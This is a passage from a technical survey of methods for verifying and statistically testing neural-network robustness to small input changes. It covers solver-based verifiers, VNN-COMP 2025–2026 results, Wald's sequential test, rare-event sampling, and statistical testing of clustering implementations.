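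A ReLU unit acts like an "if" statement, so running a network on one image determines whether each unit is on or off. Together, these settings are called the activation pattern. DeepCheck takes the pattern of a real image, treats one or two pixels as unknowns and fixes the other pixels. Within a single pattern, every unit's input is a linear expression in the unknown pixels, so the formula needs no case splits. The solver then looks for pixel values that keep every unit's setting but give a wrong label the highest score.

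DeepCheck's search misses flips outside the original input's pattern. From x = 0.2 in the one-input network, it would find the flips between 0.3 and 0.5 but not those between 0.5 and 0.7, where u is on. From x = −0.1, it would find nothing at any radius, although a flip lies only 0.4 away, because both units are off there and y stays at 0.3 throughout that pattern. A "no" proves only that no inputs sharing the original pattern flip the answer when the chosen pixels change, but Gopinath and colleagues treat it as proof that the network withstands changes to those pixels.

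The experiment used ten digit images, one for each digit, and a small network with an accuracy of 92%. In every image, changing a single pixel could flip the label. The 7 had 47 such pixels, the 2, 3 and 6 had one each, and the ten images had 126 in total. These one-pixel changes are the smallest possible by L0, but not necessarily by the other distances. For the 3, turning one pixel black made the network classify it as an 8.

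Checking all 784 pixels takes time, so DeepCheck can rank them first. It scores each pixel by multiplying its brightness by its coefficient in the expression for the predicted label. This coefficient equals the gradient. With this ranking, the search found the first flip in at most 21 attempts, compared with 71 to 516 when scanning from the top left corner.

The ranking mattered even more for pairs of pixels. A digit image has more than 300,000 possible pairs, too many for the solver, so Gopinath and colleagues tried only the 741 pairs formed from the 39 top-ranked pixels. Across the ten images, 2,830 of the 7,410 pairs could flip the label. In 819 of those pairs, neither pixel could flip it alone.

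DeepCheck also flipped labels on film reviews, where each word is represented as a list of numbers. The solver's solutions usually don't match real words, so the tool substituted the nearest real words and tested the new sentence. One review's label changed from negative to positive when "stupid" replaced "irritating" and "mode" replaced "this". Other solutions no longer flipped the label after the substitution.

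DeepCheck showed that networks can misclassify inputs that activate exactly the same units as a correctly labelled image. However, it and the two earlier designs are now mainly of historical interest as ways of proving that no flip exists.

### Bounds and branches

Current verifiers first bound how high or low the output could go, which takes less computation than examining cases. If even a pessimistic bound leaves the label unchanged, they can skip the cases.

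Suppose the one-input network starts from x = 0.5, where the label is B, and the radius is 0.15. Then x lies between 0.35 and 0.65, u between 0 and 0.3, and v between 0.35 and 0.65. Combining the highest u with the lowest v gives an upper bound on y of 0.3 − 0.35 + 0.3 = 0.25. This is above zero, so it doesn't rule out label A. The bound is too high because u is highest at x = 0.65 and v is lowest at x = 0.35, and x can't have both values at once.

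One remedy is to branch on whether u is off or on. When u is off, x is at most 0.5 and y equals 0.3 − x. When u is on, x is at least 0.5 and y equals x − 0.7. In both cases y is at most −0.05, so the label stays B and the proof is complete.

A better bound can avoid the split altogether. Over this range of x, the curve of u never rises above the straight line x − 0.35. Since v equals x, this gives

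y ≤ (x − 0.35) − x + 0.3 = −0.05

The x cancels, so the bound is no longer loose. This method, called linear bound propagation, carries straight-line limits through the network instead of plain ranges. In a deep network, the gaps between the lines and the true curves add up, so the verifier eventually has to branch as well.

A typical run starts with a quick gradient-based search for a flip. If that fails, the verifier computes bounds for the whole neighbourhood. If the bounds aren't tight enough to rule out a flip, it splits on a unit that could be either on or off and computes new bounds for each branch. It discards every branch in which the label can't change, and continues until no branches remain, it finds a flip or time runs out.

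Only uncertain units need splitting. Within 0.05 of x = 0.2, 2x − 1 is always negative and x is always positive, so neither unit needs to be split. The difficulty of a problem therefore depends less on the size of the network than on how many units can switch within the neighbourhood. For example, a tool called ReluSplitter rewrites a network into one that gives the same answers but has more uncertain units, which makes it harder to verify.

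The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, uses graphics processors to compute linear bounds. The lower line for an uncertain ReLU unit can have any slope from 0 to 1, and the program adjusts these slopes to make the final bound as tight as possible. It also includes the choices made at each split in the bounds, and adds linear conditions that exclude impossible combinations. For smaller networks it can use mixed integer programming, in which each unit has a 0-or-1 variable that records whether it is on.

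NeuralSAT works more like a traditional SMT solver. When a combination of cases fails, it records which choices clashed and skips every later combination that contains them. In the one-input network, it would need to record only once that u can't be on while v is off. Another verifier, PyRAT, splits the input range on small problems and units on larger ones.

### Results from the 2025 and 2026 competitions

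Verifiers have competed every year since 2020 in VNN-COMP, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition. A tool gains 10 points for a correct answer, loses 150 for a wrong one, and gets none for a timeout. Each tool has a time limit for every task and runs on rented cloud machines of equal cost.

α,β-CROWN won in both years. In 2026 it solved 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, or 94%, with 1,182 flips and 1,982 proofs that no flip (or other violation) exists. Its results in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, add up to 2,575 of 2,699 tasks, or 95%. The totals aren't directly comparable, because the main track grew from 16 groups of tasks to 24 and took in some harder ones.

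The overall percentages also hide large differences between kinds of network. These are α,β-CROWN's results on six groups of tasks that appeared in both years:

| Tasks | Parameters | Inputs | Time limit per task | Solved in 2025 | Solved in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 20 s | 1,080 of 1,080 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 186 of 186 | 186 of 186 |
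| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 129 of 200 | 160 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet photographs | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 s | 175 of 200 | 177 of 200 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 125 of 200 | 123 of 200 |
| VGG16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 min on average | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 |

Verifying ACAS Xu once took days and is now routine. A network's parameter count is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN solved every task on VGG16, the largest network, but some of those tasks allow changes to only a single pixel. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, but more than a third of their tasks remained unsolved even though no pixel could change by more than 1/255. The α,β-CROWN team proposed these tasks and made the networks relatively shallow and narrow because transformers are hard to verify. The individual tasks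 differ somewhat between years, so small changes in the results mean little, but the gain on CIFAR-100 is substantial.

SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, gives a rough idea of what branching contributes. It runs a gradient-based search for flips and then tries linear bounds, without branching. In 2026 it found 1,007 flips and 544 proofs that no flip exists, which were 85% and 27% of α,β-CROWN's totals. This suggests that finding flips is often fairly easy, and that the extra techniques in more complex solvers mainly help prove that there are none.

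Vibecheck took second place in 2026, solving 3,108 tasks. Its developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool.

The competition checks flips much more thoroughly than proofs. A tool that reports a flip must supply the input so the organizers can run the network on it, but a reported proof gets full credit unless another tool produces a valid flip. In 2026 a verifier called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer tasks, 77 more than α,β-CROWN, and received the top score. The test's designers had already removed most of the images for which an attack could find a flip, so a faulty verifier would have been hard to catch. Ladner and colleagues list checkable proofs as a long-term goal.

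Another group of tasks, SoundnessBench, addresses this weakness by hiding flips that standard attacks are unlikely to find. In 2026 it exposed eight incorrect or unsupported answers from NeuralSAT and one from α,β-CROWN.

### Timeouts

Any general method will probably take exponential time in the worst case. One group of competition tasks encodes random logic puzzles, each with up to 100 yes-or-no variables, as networks with a single hidden layer. Each network can produce a certain output only if its puzzle has a solution, so a verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would also be fast on every such puzzle, which computer scientists widely believe is impossible for any program. Typical cases can be easier, though, and four verifiers solved all 100 of these tasks in 2026.

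However, timeouts are common enough to affect conclusions. Ladner and colleagues report running α,β-CROWN on 60,000 tasks from six image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. It timed out on 2,994 of them, or 5%. Those timeouts took about 35 days of computing, on networks whose training was meant to make them provably robust.

For two of the classifiers, the timeouts leave open which is more robust. Both label CIFAR-10 photographs, and the radius is 2/255:

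| Network | Correct on original images | Correct and proved free of flips | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| Wider | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |

The solver proved a larger share of images free of flips for the standard network than for the wider one. But if every image that timed out is also free of flips, the wider network's share is larger, at 74.6% compared with 72.6%, so a longer time limit could reverse the order. A timeout shouldn't count as either a pass or a failure, and a tester who still needs an answer may have to combine the solver with sampling.

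### Exact arithmetic and real computers

Most solvers and verifiers treat a network's arithmetic as exact. The program that runs the network rounds nearly every result, so it computes a slightly different function.

Suppose a computer rounds the output of each unit in the one-input network to two decimal places. At x = 0.296, exact arithmetic gives y = 0.004 and label A, but the computer rounds v up to 0.30, which gives y = 0 and label B. A solver would correctly prove that the exact network has no flip within 0.096 of x = 0.2, but the rounded version has one at that distance.

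Real computers keep many more digits, so the discrepancies are tiny. They still matter because solvers tend to return solutions at the edge of what the conditions allow, such as x = 0.3, where y is exactly zero. A tester can reduce the risk by requiring y to be below a small negative number instead of zero, and by running every reported flip through the real program.

In the 2025 competition, Kaulen and colleagues found that the same input could produce a flip on one machine and not on another, so they scored everything twice, once with no tolerance and once with a tolerance of one part in a million. A verifier called NNV had reported that 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 tasks had no flip, which earned it the top CIFAR-100 score under the first method. When the tolerance was applied, the organizers counted 19 of those reports as wrong, and NNV's score fell to zero.

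A tolerance that allows inputs to lie slightly outside the neighbourhood can make two contradictory answers acceptable under the rules. If a flip exists within the tolerance but not inside the neighbourhood, one verifier could prove that there is no flip while another produces one.

For 2026, the organizers required the input to meet its limits exactly and computed the output with one fixed version of the software. If the output met the conditions for a flip only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still got its points, but the result couldn't count against another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise because an input very close to the boundary may still get a different label from different software.

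## Deciding by statistical test when to stop

When a constraint solver times out, a tester can still randomly sample altered copies of a picture and count how many flip the label. If none do, the tester has to decide when to stop sampling. Fixing the number of samples in advance can waste a lot of effort, because the answer is sometimes clear after a handful. In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald devised a test that takes one sample at a time and stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

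### Wald's sequential test

The sequential probability ratio test (SPRT) compares two hypotheses about the flip probability. Suppose a tester wants to know whether random changes flip a label 10% of the time or only 1%. A sample without a flip is 0.99/0.90 = 1.1 times as likely under the 1% hypothesis, while a flip is 0.10/0.01 = 10 times as likely under the 10% hypothesis. The tester tracks the likelihood ratio of the 1% hypothesis to the 10% hypothesis, starting at 1, multiplying by 1.1 after every sample without a flip and dividing by 10 after every flip.

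In general, if the flip probability is a under the null hypothesis and b under the alternative, the likelihood ratio after n samples with k flips is

Λ = bᵏ(1 − b)ⁿ⁻ᵏ / aᵏ(1 − a)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

The test stops when Λ reaches either of Wald's two thresholds, (1 − β)/α or β/(1 − α). Here α is the accepted risk of a Type I error (rejecting the null hypothesis when it is true), and β is the accepted risk of a Type II error (accepting the null hypothesis when the alternative is true).

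With both risks at 1%, the thresholds are 99 and 1/99. In the example, 49 clean samples in a row are enough to reject the 10% hypothesis, because 1.1⁴⁹ is about 107. Two flips at the start bring the ratio down to 1/100, which is low enough to accept the 10% hypothesis. A single flip raises the number of clean samples needed to reject it from 49 to 73.

The thresholds limit the errors because every sequence of results that ends with Λ at 99 or above is at least 99 times as probable under the alternative as under the null. The probabilities of these sequences under the alternative add up to at most 1, so under the null they add up to at most 1/99. This holds however long the sequences are, so the tester can check the ratio after every sample without exceeding this bound. With an ordinary fixed-size test, checking after every sample and stopping at the first favourable result would raise the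 error rate.

If the true flip probability is 4%, neither hypothesis is correct, and the test may end with either answer. The range between the two values, here 1% to 10%, is the indifference region. A wider region makes the test faster, but its answer rules out less.

The test also needs more samples when the true probability is closer to the values being tested. Zuliani, Platzer and Clarke (2010), in *Bayesian Statistical Model Checking with Application to Stateflow/Simulink Verification*, applied a Bayesian relative of Wald's test to simulations of an engine's fuel controller with random sensor faults. They tested whether the engine had at least a 90% chance of running for 100 seconds without losing fuel for a full second. The test needed 8 simulations to reject this claim when the true probability was about 36%, and 710 when it was about 85%.

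### A limit of 1,146 clean samples

MAYA, the program that Raj and colleagues built to find flips in OpenCV's human detector, uses the SPRT to decide when to stop searching for a flip in a picture. The null hypothesis is that the detector is at most 99% correct, and the alternative is that it is at least 99.9999% correct. The Type I error rate is 0.00001.

MAYA stops at the first flip in any case, so the test matters only as long as every sample is clean. Each clean sample multiplies Λ by 0.999999/0.99, or about 1.0101, and Λ has to reach about 100,000. The number of samples needed is therefore

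n = ln(100,000) / ln(0.999999/0.99) ≈ 1,146

With these settings the test isn't really sequential. It amounts to a fixed limit of 1,146 samples.

Reaching the limit shows that the detector is more than 99% correct on samples of this kind. It doesn't show that the detector is 99.9999% correct, because the indifference region covers everything in between:

| True flip probability | Chance of 1,146 clean samples |
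|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.001% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 32% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 89% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.9% |

A detector that fails once in 10,000 trials would still usually pass, even though its failure rate is a hundred times what the alternative hypothesis allows. To rule out every success rate below 99.9999% with the same Type I error, a tester would need about 11.5 million samples without a failure. MAYA's server tried about five altered pictures per second, so testing one picture this way would take nearly four weeks.

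One of MAYA's own searches found its first flip only after 1,385 perturbations. If every perturbation counts as a sample, a search that stopped strictly at the limit of 1,146 would have missed that flip and ended with a favourable verdict on the detector.

Raj and colleagues also write that Wald's test assumes a uniform prior, under which every flip probability is equally likely at the outset. Wald's classical test has no prior, but the Bayesian version does. Zuliani and colleagues average the likelihoods over the prior and prove that a threshold of T keeps each type of error below 1/T. With a uniform prior and a threshold of 100,000, MAYA would need only about 520 clean samples. But the bound applies to the average error over all the detectors that the null hypothesis covers, and most of them are correct far less than 99% of the time. A detector that is correct exactly 99% of the time would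 pass about 0.5% of the time, some 500 times the nominal error.

### Recovering the label of a suspect picture

The same test can help defend a classifier. In *SATYA*, Raj, Pullum and colleagues (2017) used it to recover the original label of a picture that an attacker may have altered.

Sampling directly around an altered picture works only at the right distance, as the earlier CaffeNet results showed. The best distance depends on how far the picture lies inside the region with the wrong label, which the defender doesn't know. SATYA removes this dependence by first moving to the boundary:

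1. It records the network's top label, l₁, and the runner-up, l₂.
2. It follows the gradient, changing the picture step by step until the label becomes l₂.
3. It searches between the last two pictures, halving the gap each time, until it has a picture on the boundary between l₁ and l₂.
4. It samples random pictures at a fixed distance from the boundary picture and tests whether most of them get the label l₂.

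In a trial, this recovered the label for 97.4% of 1,000 altered pictures at a distance of 50 and 92.6% at 500, so the choice of distance mattered much less. The method relies on the boundary being curved, because around a point on a flat boundary each label would get about half of the samples and the vote would be close to a tie.

The test compares two values for the share of samples labelled l₂, 0.47 and 0.53, with an error probability of one in a million for each hypothesis. Each sample labelled l₂ multiplies the likelihood ratio by 0.53/0.47, or about 1.128, and every other sample divides it by the same number. Since ln(999,999)/ln(0.53/0.47) is just under 115, the test stops when the number of samples labelled l₂ and the number of all other samples differ by 115.

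If 80% of the samples are labelled l₂, the lead grows by 0.6 per sample on average, and the test takes about 190 samples. At 60% it takes about 575, and at 53% about 1,900. In the experiments, 200 samples were enough for about half of the altered pictures with CaffeNet and about 80% with GoogLeNet, a second image network. Pictures that the network had originally labelled with low confidence needed the most samples.

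SATYA stops after at most 2,000 samples and goes with the majority. This limit keeps the running time down but weakens the guarantee. If the true share of l₂ is 53%, the majority after 2,000 samples is wrong about 0.4% of the time rather than once in a million.

Raj and colleagues tested SATYA on 50,000 pictures altered by DeepFool. It recovered the label for 95.76% of them with CaffeNet and 97.43% with GoogLeNet. CaffeNet labels only 73.76% of unaltered pictures correctly, so the 95.76% presumably measures how often SATYA restored the network's original answer, correct or not. On unaltered pictures, the defence reduced CaffeNet's accuracy to 71.99% and GoogLeNet's by less than one percentage point. Most pictures took less than four seconds, and the slowest altered one took 27 seconds.

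Sampling around the altered picture itself does nearly as well if the defender knows the best distance. On 10,000 pictures, it recovered 93.40% for CaffeNet and 96.55% for GoogLeNet, while SATYA recovered 95.52% and 97.69%.

SATYA's main weakness is that it considers only the top two labels. Raj and colleagues acknowledge that this suits DeepFool, which stops at the first wrong label it reaches and so leaves the correct one in second place. An attack that pushed further could drop the correct label to third, where SATYA would never find it. The experiments also used pictures designed to fool the networks without SATYA, and did not test an attacker who knew about the defence and looked for a picture whose nearby boundary favours the wrong label. The 95–97% figures therefore apply to DeepFool, not to attacks in general.

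### Why the samples must be independent

Multiplying the ratio by a fixed factor after each sample is valid only if the samples are independent and each has the same chance of a flip. Random draws from a fixed distribution meet both conditions, provided the classifier's answer for one picture doesn't depend on the pictures it saw before.

A search that learns from earlier results does not meet the requirements that samples be independent and that the chance of a flip stay constant. MAYA, for example, used the gap between an object classifier's two highest scores to guide its search for flips, so each new picture depended on the earlier ones and the chance of a flip changed during the search.

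Suppose flips fill 5% of a neighbourhood, all in one corner. The chance that 1,146 independent samples would all miss that corner is about 3 in 10²⁶. A search that starts at a random point and then makes only tiny moves would miss it about 95% of the time, however many pictures it tried. If the tester counted those pictures as 1,146 independent samples, the SPRT result would look like strong evidence that flips are rare.

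A good search is more likely to err in the other direction, because it moves toward the decision boundary and finds flips that random sampling would miss. If such a search finds no flips, that may be more reassuring than finding none in the same number of random samples. But the SPRT can't measure how much more reassuring it is, and the test's Type I error is no longer meaningful.

To combine a guided search with a valid error rate, a tester can search first and then draw fresh, independent samples for the test. The tester can also treat each complete search, started from an independently chosen random point, as one sample. The test then bounds the probability that such a search finds a flip, which may be closer to what the tester wants to know. This second method takes a lot of computation, since 1,146 clean samples would require 1,146 complete searches.

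### Estimating very rare flips

Rare-event methods deliberately reuse earlier samples and account for the reuse in the calculation. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) uses one such method, adaptive multi-level splitting, which breaks a tiny probability into a product of larger ones.

The method gives each altered picture a danger score, which is the highest score of any other label minus the score of the original label. A flip occurs when this reaches zero. The program draws, say, 10,000 altered pictures at random and sets a cut-off at the danger score that only 10% of them exceed. It discards the rest, copies the remaining pictures until there are 10,000 again, and changes each copy at random, rejecting any change that would take its score below the cut-off. The next round starts from these pictures and sets a higher cut-off.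 Each round multiplies the estimated probability of a flip by about 0.1, and the process ends when the cut-off reaches zero.

The earlier example, with a flip probability of 4 in 10¹⁵, would take 15 rounds. With 1,000 random moves per picture in each round, the program would run the classifier about 150 million times. Plain sampling would need about 250 trillion runs, on average, to find one flip.

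Webb and colleagues compared the two methods on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Solvers had already shown that violations existed for 172 of 500 questions about this network and not for the other 328. Plain sampling with 10 billion samples missed the violations in 8 of the 172. Splitting found violations in all 172, and neither method reported any in the other 328. A typical run took about 3 seconds with splitting and about 3 minutes with plain sampling.

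The method also worked on an image network with about two million parameters, where each estimate took 5 to 15 minutes. On a smaller network for handwritten digits, it showed that training against changes of up to 0.1 per pixel made the network more robust at 0.2, but that robustness at 0.3 began to fall after about 20 rounds. A competing method that produces proofs ran out of memory at 0.2 and 0.3.

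Splitting is conclusive only when it finds a flip, which anyone can then check. If it finds none, it stops when its estimate falls below a chosen floor and reports zero. This zero is an estimate with no stated chance of error, and it depends on the random moves exploring each level well. The method also relies on danger scores rising as inputs get closer to a flip, so it could miss a small, isolated region of flips surrounded by low scores.

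### A yes or no within a tolerance

*Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020) presents PROVERO, which does not handle extremely rare flips but in exchange gives a firm guarantee. The tester chooses a threshold θ, a tolerance η and an error rate δ. PROVERO returns "yes" with probability at least 1 − δ if the flip probability is at most θ, and "no" with at least the same probability if it is above θ + η. The guarantee requires only that the samples are independent.

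A plain estimate with this guarantee needs 12 ln(1/δ)/η² samples, where δ is the error rate and η is the tolerance. For a threshold of 10%, a tolerance of 0.1 percentage points and an error rate of 1%, that is about 55 million samples, even if the flip probability is far from 10%.

PROVERO first tests whether the probability is far below or far above the threshold, which takes few samples. It tests closer to the threshold only if the result is unclear. Each step halves the gap between the two values it distinguishes. To keep the total chance of error below δ, PROVERO allows each step only a fraction of δ. If the true flip probability in the example is 30%, it needs 4,246 samples.

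Wald's test would do at least as well here. With hypotheses of 10% and 10.1% and error rates of 1%, it would stop after about 2,100 samples on average. Baluta and colleagues compared PROVERO's sample counts only with plain estimation, so the 27-fold to 687-fold savings they report come largely from stopping early rather than from anything specific to PROVERO.

PROVERO gave answers for five large photograph classifiers, with 15 to 50 million hidden units, while ERAN, a solver-style verifier, timed out on all five. On 33 smaller digit networks, ERAN was inconclusive for more than half of the images when changes could exceed 0.05 per pixel, while PROVERO gave a definite answer in over 95% of those cases. PROVERO took about 30 seconds and 80,000 samples per image. It can also test networks that add random noise to their calculations, which ERAN can't handle.

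However, a yes from PROVERO is a weaker guarantee than a yes from ERAN, which means that the neighbourhood contains no flips. For the digit networks, PROVERO used a threshold of 0.01% and a tolerance of 0.1%, so its yes rules out only flip probabilities above 0.11%. A neighbourhood as large as that of a digit image could still contain an enormous number of flips.

Baluta and colleagues argue that PROVERO's answers are still informative about attacks. For each image, they found the largest radius at which PROVERO answered yes to a threshold of 0.1%, and compared it with the smallest change that a gradient-based attack needed. The correlation averaged 0.86 for one attack and 0.84 for another, with 25 images per network. This fits the flat-boundary formula, in which the flip probability depends on the ratio of the boundary's distance to the radius. PROVERO's radius may therefore be useful for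 ranking images or networks, but it is much larger than the change an attacker would need.

### Extrapolating from the scores

Counting flips uses only one bit per sample. *RoMA* (Levy and Katz, 2021) uses the classifier's scores instead, so it can estimate the probability of a flip even when no sample has flipped.

For each altered picture, RoMA records the highest score the network gives to any label other than the original. If 1,000 such scores follow a normal distribution, their mean and standard deviation are enough to calculate how often a score would exceed a chosen limit. In one example, the mean was 0.499, the standard deviation 0.059 and the limit 0.6. The limit is about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, so about 96% of altered pictures should score below it.

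Levy and Katz count a flip only when the classifier gives the wrong answer a score of at least 60%. They argue that a safety-critical system should warn its operator when its confidence is lower.

The scores usually aren't normally distributed. On a network for small colour photographs, they passed a normality test for fewer than 13% of 10,000 images. When they fail, RoMA applies the Box–Cox transformation, which replaces each score x with (x^λ − 1)/λ, where λ is chosen to make the distribution as normal as possible. If the transformed scores still fail the test, RoMA returns no result. It returned a result in 82% of cases in one experiment and 90% in another. The averages leave out the other images, which may be more or less robust than those included.

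In the second experiment, wrong answers above the limit were more likely for cats (2.9%) than for trucks (0.6%). A single average for the whole network would have hidden this difference.

Passing the normality test means only that the test found no clear departure from a normal curve in 1,000 samples. This is weaker than the guarantee of sound results that Levy and Katz claim. Those samples seldom reach beyond three or four standard deviations from the mean. Levy and Katz cite an aviation standard that allows an extremely improbable failure no more than once in a billion hours of operation, and a probability of one in a billion corresponds to six standard deviations. At that distance, the estimate depends entirely on the assumed normal curve, which can't be exactly right because scores between 0 and 1 have no infinite tail.

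Later papers have nevertheless drawn on *RoMA*. *Statistical Runtime Verification for LLMs via Robustness Estimation* (2025) compares it with a method that calculates the exact probability, and reports errors of no more than 1% wherever the exact method finished within 24 hours. It also extends RoMA to language models, including their resistance to typing errors. An error of up to 1% is acceptable when the answer is 96%, but the comparison doesn't show whether RoMA is accurate for probabilities around one in a billion. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which proposes a statistical framework for AI regulation, likens RoMA to aviation safety practice, where engineers treat failures as natural events.

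In *gRoMA*, Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz (2023) extended the method from single images to whole categories. Their program measures how often the score for a category's label stays nearly unchanged. It runs RoMA on 100 images from the category, averages the results and adds an error bound. The results for ten categories ranged from 99.52% for cats and ships to 99.91% for airplanes, and each category took less than 21 minutes.

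The error bound is too loose to support that ranking. The true value could differ from the estimate by five percentage points, while the best and worst categories differ by only 0.39. The airplane pictures also all showed one model, the Airbus A320-200, and Levy and colleagues expected this to raise the score.

The calculation behind the bound is also optimistic. It uses Hoeffding's inequality, which requires the range of values each result can take. Levy and colleagues estimated this range from the results themselves, as five standard deviations on either side, and put the chance of a larger error at less than 0.16% for every category. If the range is instead taken as the full interval from 0 to 1, the inequality guarantees nothing for 100 images, and reaching 0.16% would require about 1,430 images per category.

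### Combinations of everyday changes

All these methods test one kind of change at a time, but fog, motion blur and glare may affect a camera image together. *TestifAI* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) estimates how well a classifier performs under such combinations without testing them all.

Three kinds of change, each at six levels of severity including zero, give 216 combinations. TestifAI runs the 91 that involve at most two changes at once. It then trains a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to predict the classifier's accuracy on the other 125.

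If the changes acted independently, such a model would be unnecessary. A classifier with 90% accuracy under one change and 80% under another would have 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% accuracy under both. Arif and colleagues propose checking for independence with a chi-squared test, which sums the squared differences between predicted and observed accuracies, each divided by its expected variance. With 10,000 images, an observed accuracy of 70% would lie more than four standard errors from the predicted 72%.

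This independence concerns the effects of the changes, not the samples. The product rule is also flawed even when the changes are harmless. One of the tested classifiers is right on 94.7% of unaltered images. Two changes with no effect would leave its accuracy at 94.7%, but the product rule predicts 89.7% because it counts the original errors twice.

The random forest does not use the product rule. On five tasks, including traffic signs and pairs of questions, Arif and colleagues report an overall estimation error below 7% and 60–80% fewer runs of the classifier. Errors were larger, up to 10.9 percentage points, in the hardest region, where all three changes were severe and every value was a prediction.

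Part of the saving comes from a stopping rule. TestifAI processes images in batches of 100 and stops when the accuracy changes by less than 0.005 from batch to batch over a window of three. Because the accuracy of a batch of 100 moves in steps of 0.01, the rule in effect requires several batches in a row to have exactly the same number of correct answers. That happens fairly often when nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong, and seldom in between. Arif and colleagues chose the settings by experiment and give no error rate for them. To decide only whether accuracy is above or below a required level, one could apply Wald's test to the same images, in random order, and stop with a known risk of being wrong.

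## Joining the solver and the test

Constraint solvers can run out of time, and random sampling misses rare flips. Several research groups have combined the two methods, dividing the work between them in quite different ways.

### The 2016 method

Ramanathan and colleagues presented their combination at DATE (2016), a European conference on electronic design and testing. They had embedded systems in mind, from implanted medical devices to swarms of drones. Test cases that expose subtle errors in machine-learning code are very hard to write for such systems.

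Ramanathan and colleagues use a measure of distance to abstract the data into symbols. A symbolic decision procedure, the kind of reasoning a constraint solver performs, then helps find inputs at which a minor change makes the algorithm fail. They combine this search with statistical hypothesis testing.

One of Ramanathan and colleagues' targets was k-means, an algorithm that sorts points into k clusters. It starts with k centres, assigns every point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. The method found subtle bugs in k-means implementations, such as bit flips, which they say randomized testing doesn't readily detect.

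The other target was OpenCV's human detector, which missed people in altered video frames that look identical to the originals. Three of the 2016 authors later worked on MAYA, and Raj and colleagues describe the earlier approach as changing individual bits of the image. They consider this kind of approach slow because it doesn't use the structure of the image. They count about 200 million bits in an ordinary image. A program that tried a million changes per second could test each bit on its own in a little over three minutes, but testing every pair would take more than 600 years.

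The detector experiment established that such frames exist, not how often a camera would record one.

### Why random tests miss a bit flip

A bit flip is an error that turns a single 0 into a 1 or the reverse, and is unrelated to a flip of the label. Its effect depends on which bit changes. In the usual 32-bit format for decimal numbers, an error in the lowest bit of 5.0 changes the number by about 0.0000005, while other single-bit errors turn it into 2.5 or −5.

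Such an error can escape random testing. Suppose a k-means program corrupts a distance only when one input has a particular 32-bit value. There are about 4.3 billion possible values, so a million random tests have about a 0.02% chance of finding the bug. An even chance takes about three billion tests. After a million clean tests, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the bug affects fewer than 3 inputs in a million, but this correct bound doesn't help find the bug.

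A solver that works from the program's code represents the bug's trigger as a condition, "x equals this value", and can return the value directly. If the bug needs two particular values at once, the chance that a million random tests will find it drops to about 5 in 100 trillion, while the solver has only one more equation to satisfy.

This works only for errors in the code. If radiation damages a bit in memory, that fault does not appear in the code, so the tester has to add it to the formula as an extra unknown, for example by letting at most one bit of the stored centres be wrong.

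The other bug acts on every run but rarely changes a point's cluster. Suppose the centres are at 0 and 10, and the program adds 0.0001 to every distance from the centre at 10. A point x then goes to the centre at 0 whenever x < 10 − x + 0.0001, which moves the dividing line from 5 to 5.00005. Only one point in 200,000 between 0 and 10 lands in the wrong cluster, so ten thousand random points would include one only about 5% of the time. A solver can look for an x that the correct formula assigns to 10 and the program assigns to 0.

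### A false alarm in correct code

That query requires a correct formula to compare with. For a program without one, the tester can use the rule that nearby inputs should get the same answer, and look for nearby inputs with very different outputs.

Applied to k-means, this rule marks correct code as faulty. With centres at 0 and 10, a correct program puts 4.99 in one cluster and 5.01 in the other. These points differ by only 0.02, so a search for sensitive pairs will report them. The faulty program has a similar pair at 5.00004 and 5.00006. Every program that divides a line into two or more clusters has such a pair, so sensitivity alone can't distinguish the correct program from the faulty one.

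The tester has to check each reported pair by other means. This is easy for k-means, because anyone can compute which centre is closer. A person detector has no such formula, but the tester can look at the two frames, and the alarm is real if both plainly show the same pedestrian. The 2016 method therefore suits the detector better than k-means in this respect, even though k-means is a much simpler program.

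Complete runs of k-means raise a further problem, because correct code can give different answers for the same data. Take four points at the corners of a rectangle 4 units wide and 2 units high, and ask for two clusters. If the program starts with the two bottom corners as its centres, it ends with a left pair and a right pair, and the squared distances from points to centres add up to 4. If it starts with the two left corners, it ends with a top pair and a bottom pair, the sum is 16, and further steps don't reduce it. So a program that uses the first points in the file as its starting centres can change its answer when someone sorts the file.

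*METTLE* (2018), a method for testing clustering programs with metamorphic relations, includes this check. When only the order of the data changed, k-means gave an inconsistent result in 5 of 100 trials, and FarthestFirst, another clustering algorithm, did so in 90. By METTLE's measure of inconsistency, three of the five k-means cases were below 1% and the other two were above 46%. The rectangle shows that a large change like this needn't come from a bug, though a user who expects the order not to matter would still want to know about it.

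### Comparing clustering programs by their statistics

If two runs of one correct program can disagree, a single disagreement between two programs is weak evidence that either has a bug. In *Statistically rigorous testing of clustering implementations* (2019), Yin, Musco and colleagues run different implementations of a clustering algorithm on the same data and use a hypothesis test to compare the distributions of their results.

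Suppose one toolkit finds the better split of some data in 90 of 100 runs and another finds it in 70. If both had the same underlying success rate, a gap this large would arise by chance about 4 times in 10,000. The tester can conclude that the toolkits differ, but not that either is at fault.

Yin and colleagues did this with widely used algorithms in popular machine-learning toolkits, on data from the Penn Machine Learning Benchmark, and found statistically significant differences. Toolkits can disagree even on hierarchical clustering, which has no random steps. There, a single disagreement is enough to show that two programs compute different things, so no statistical test is needed.

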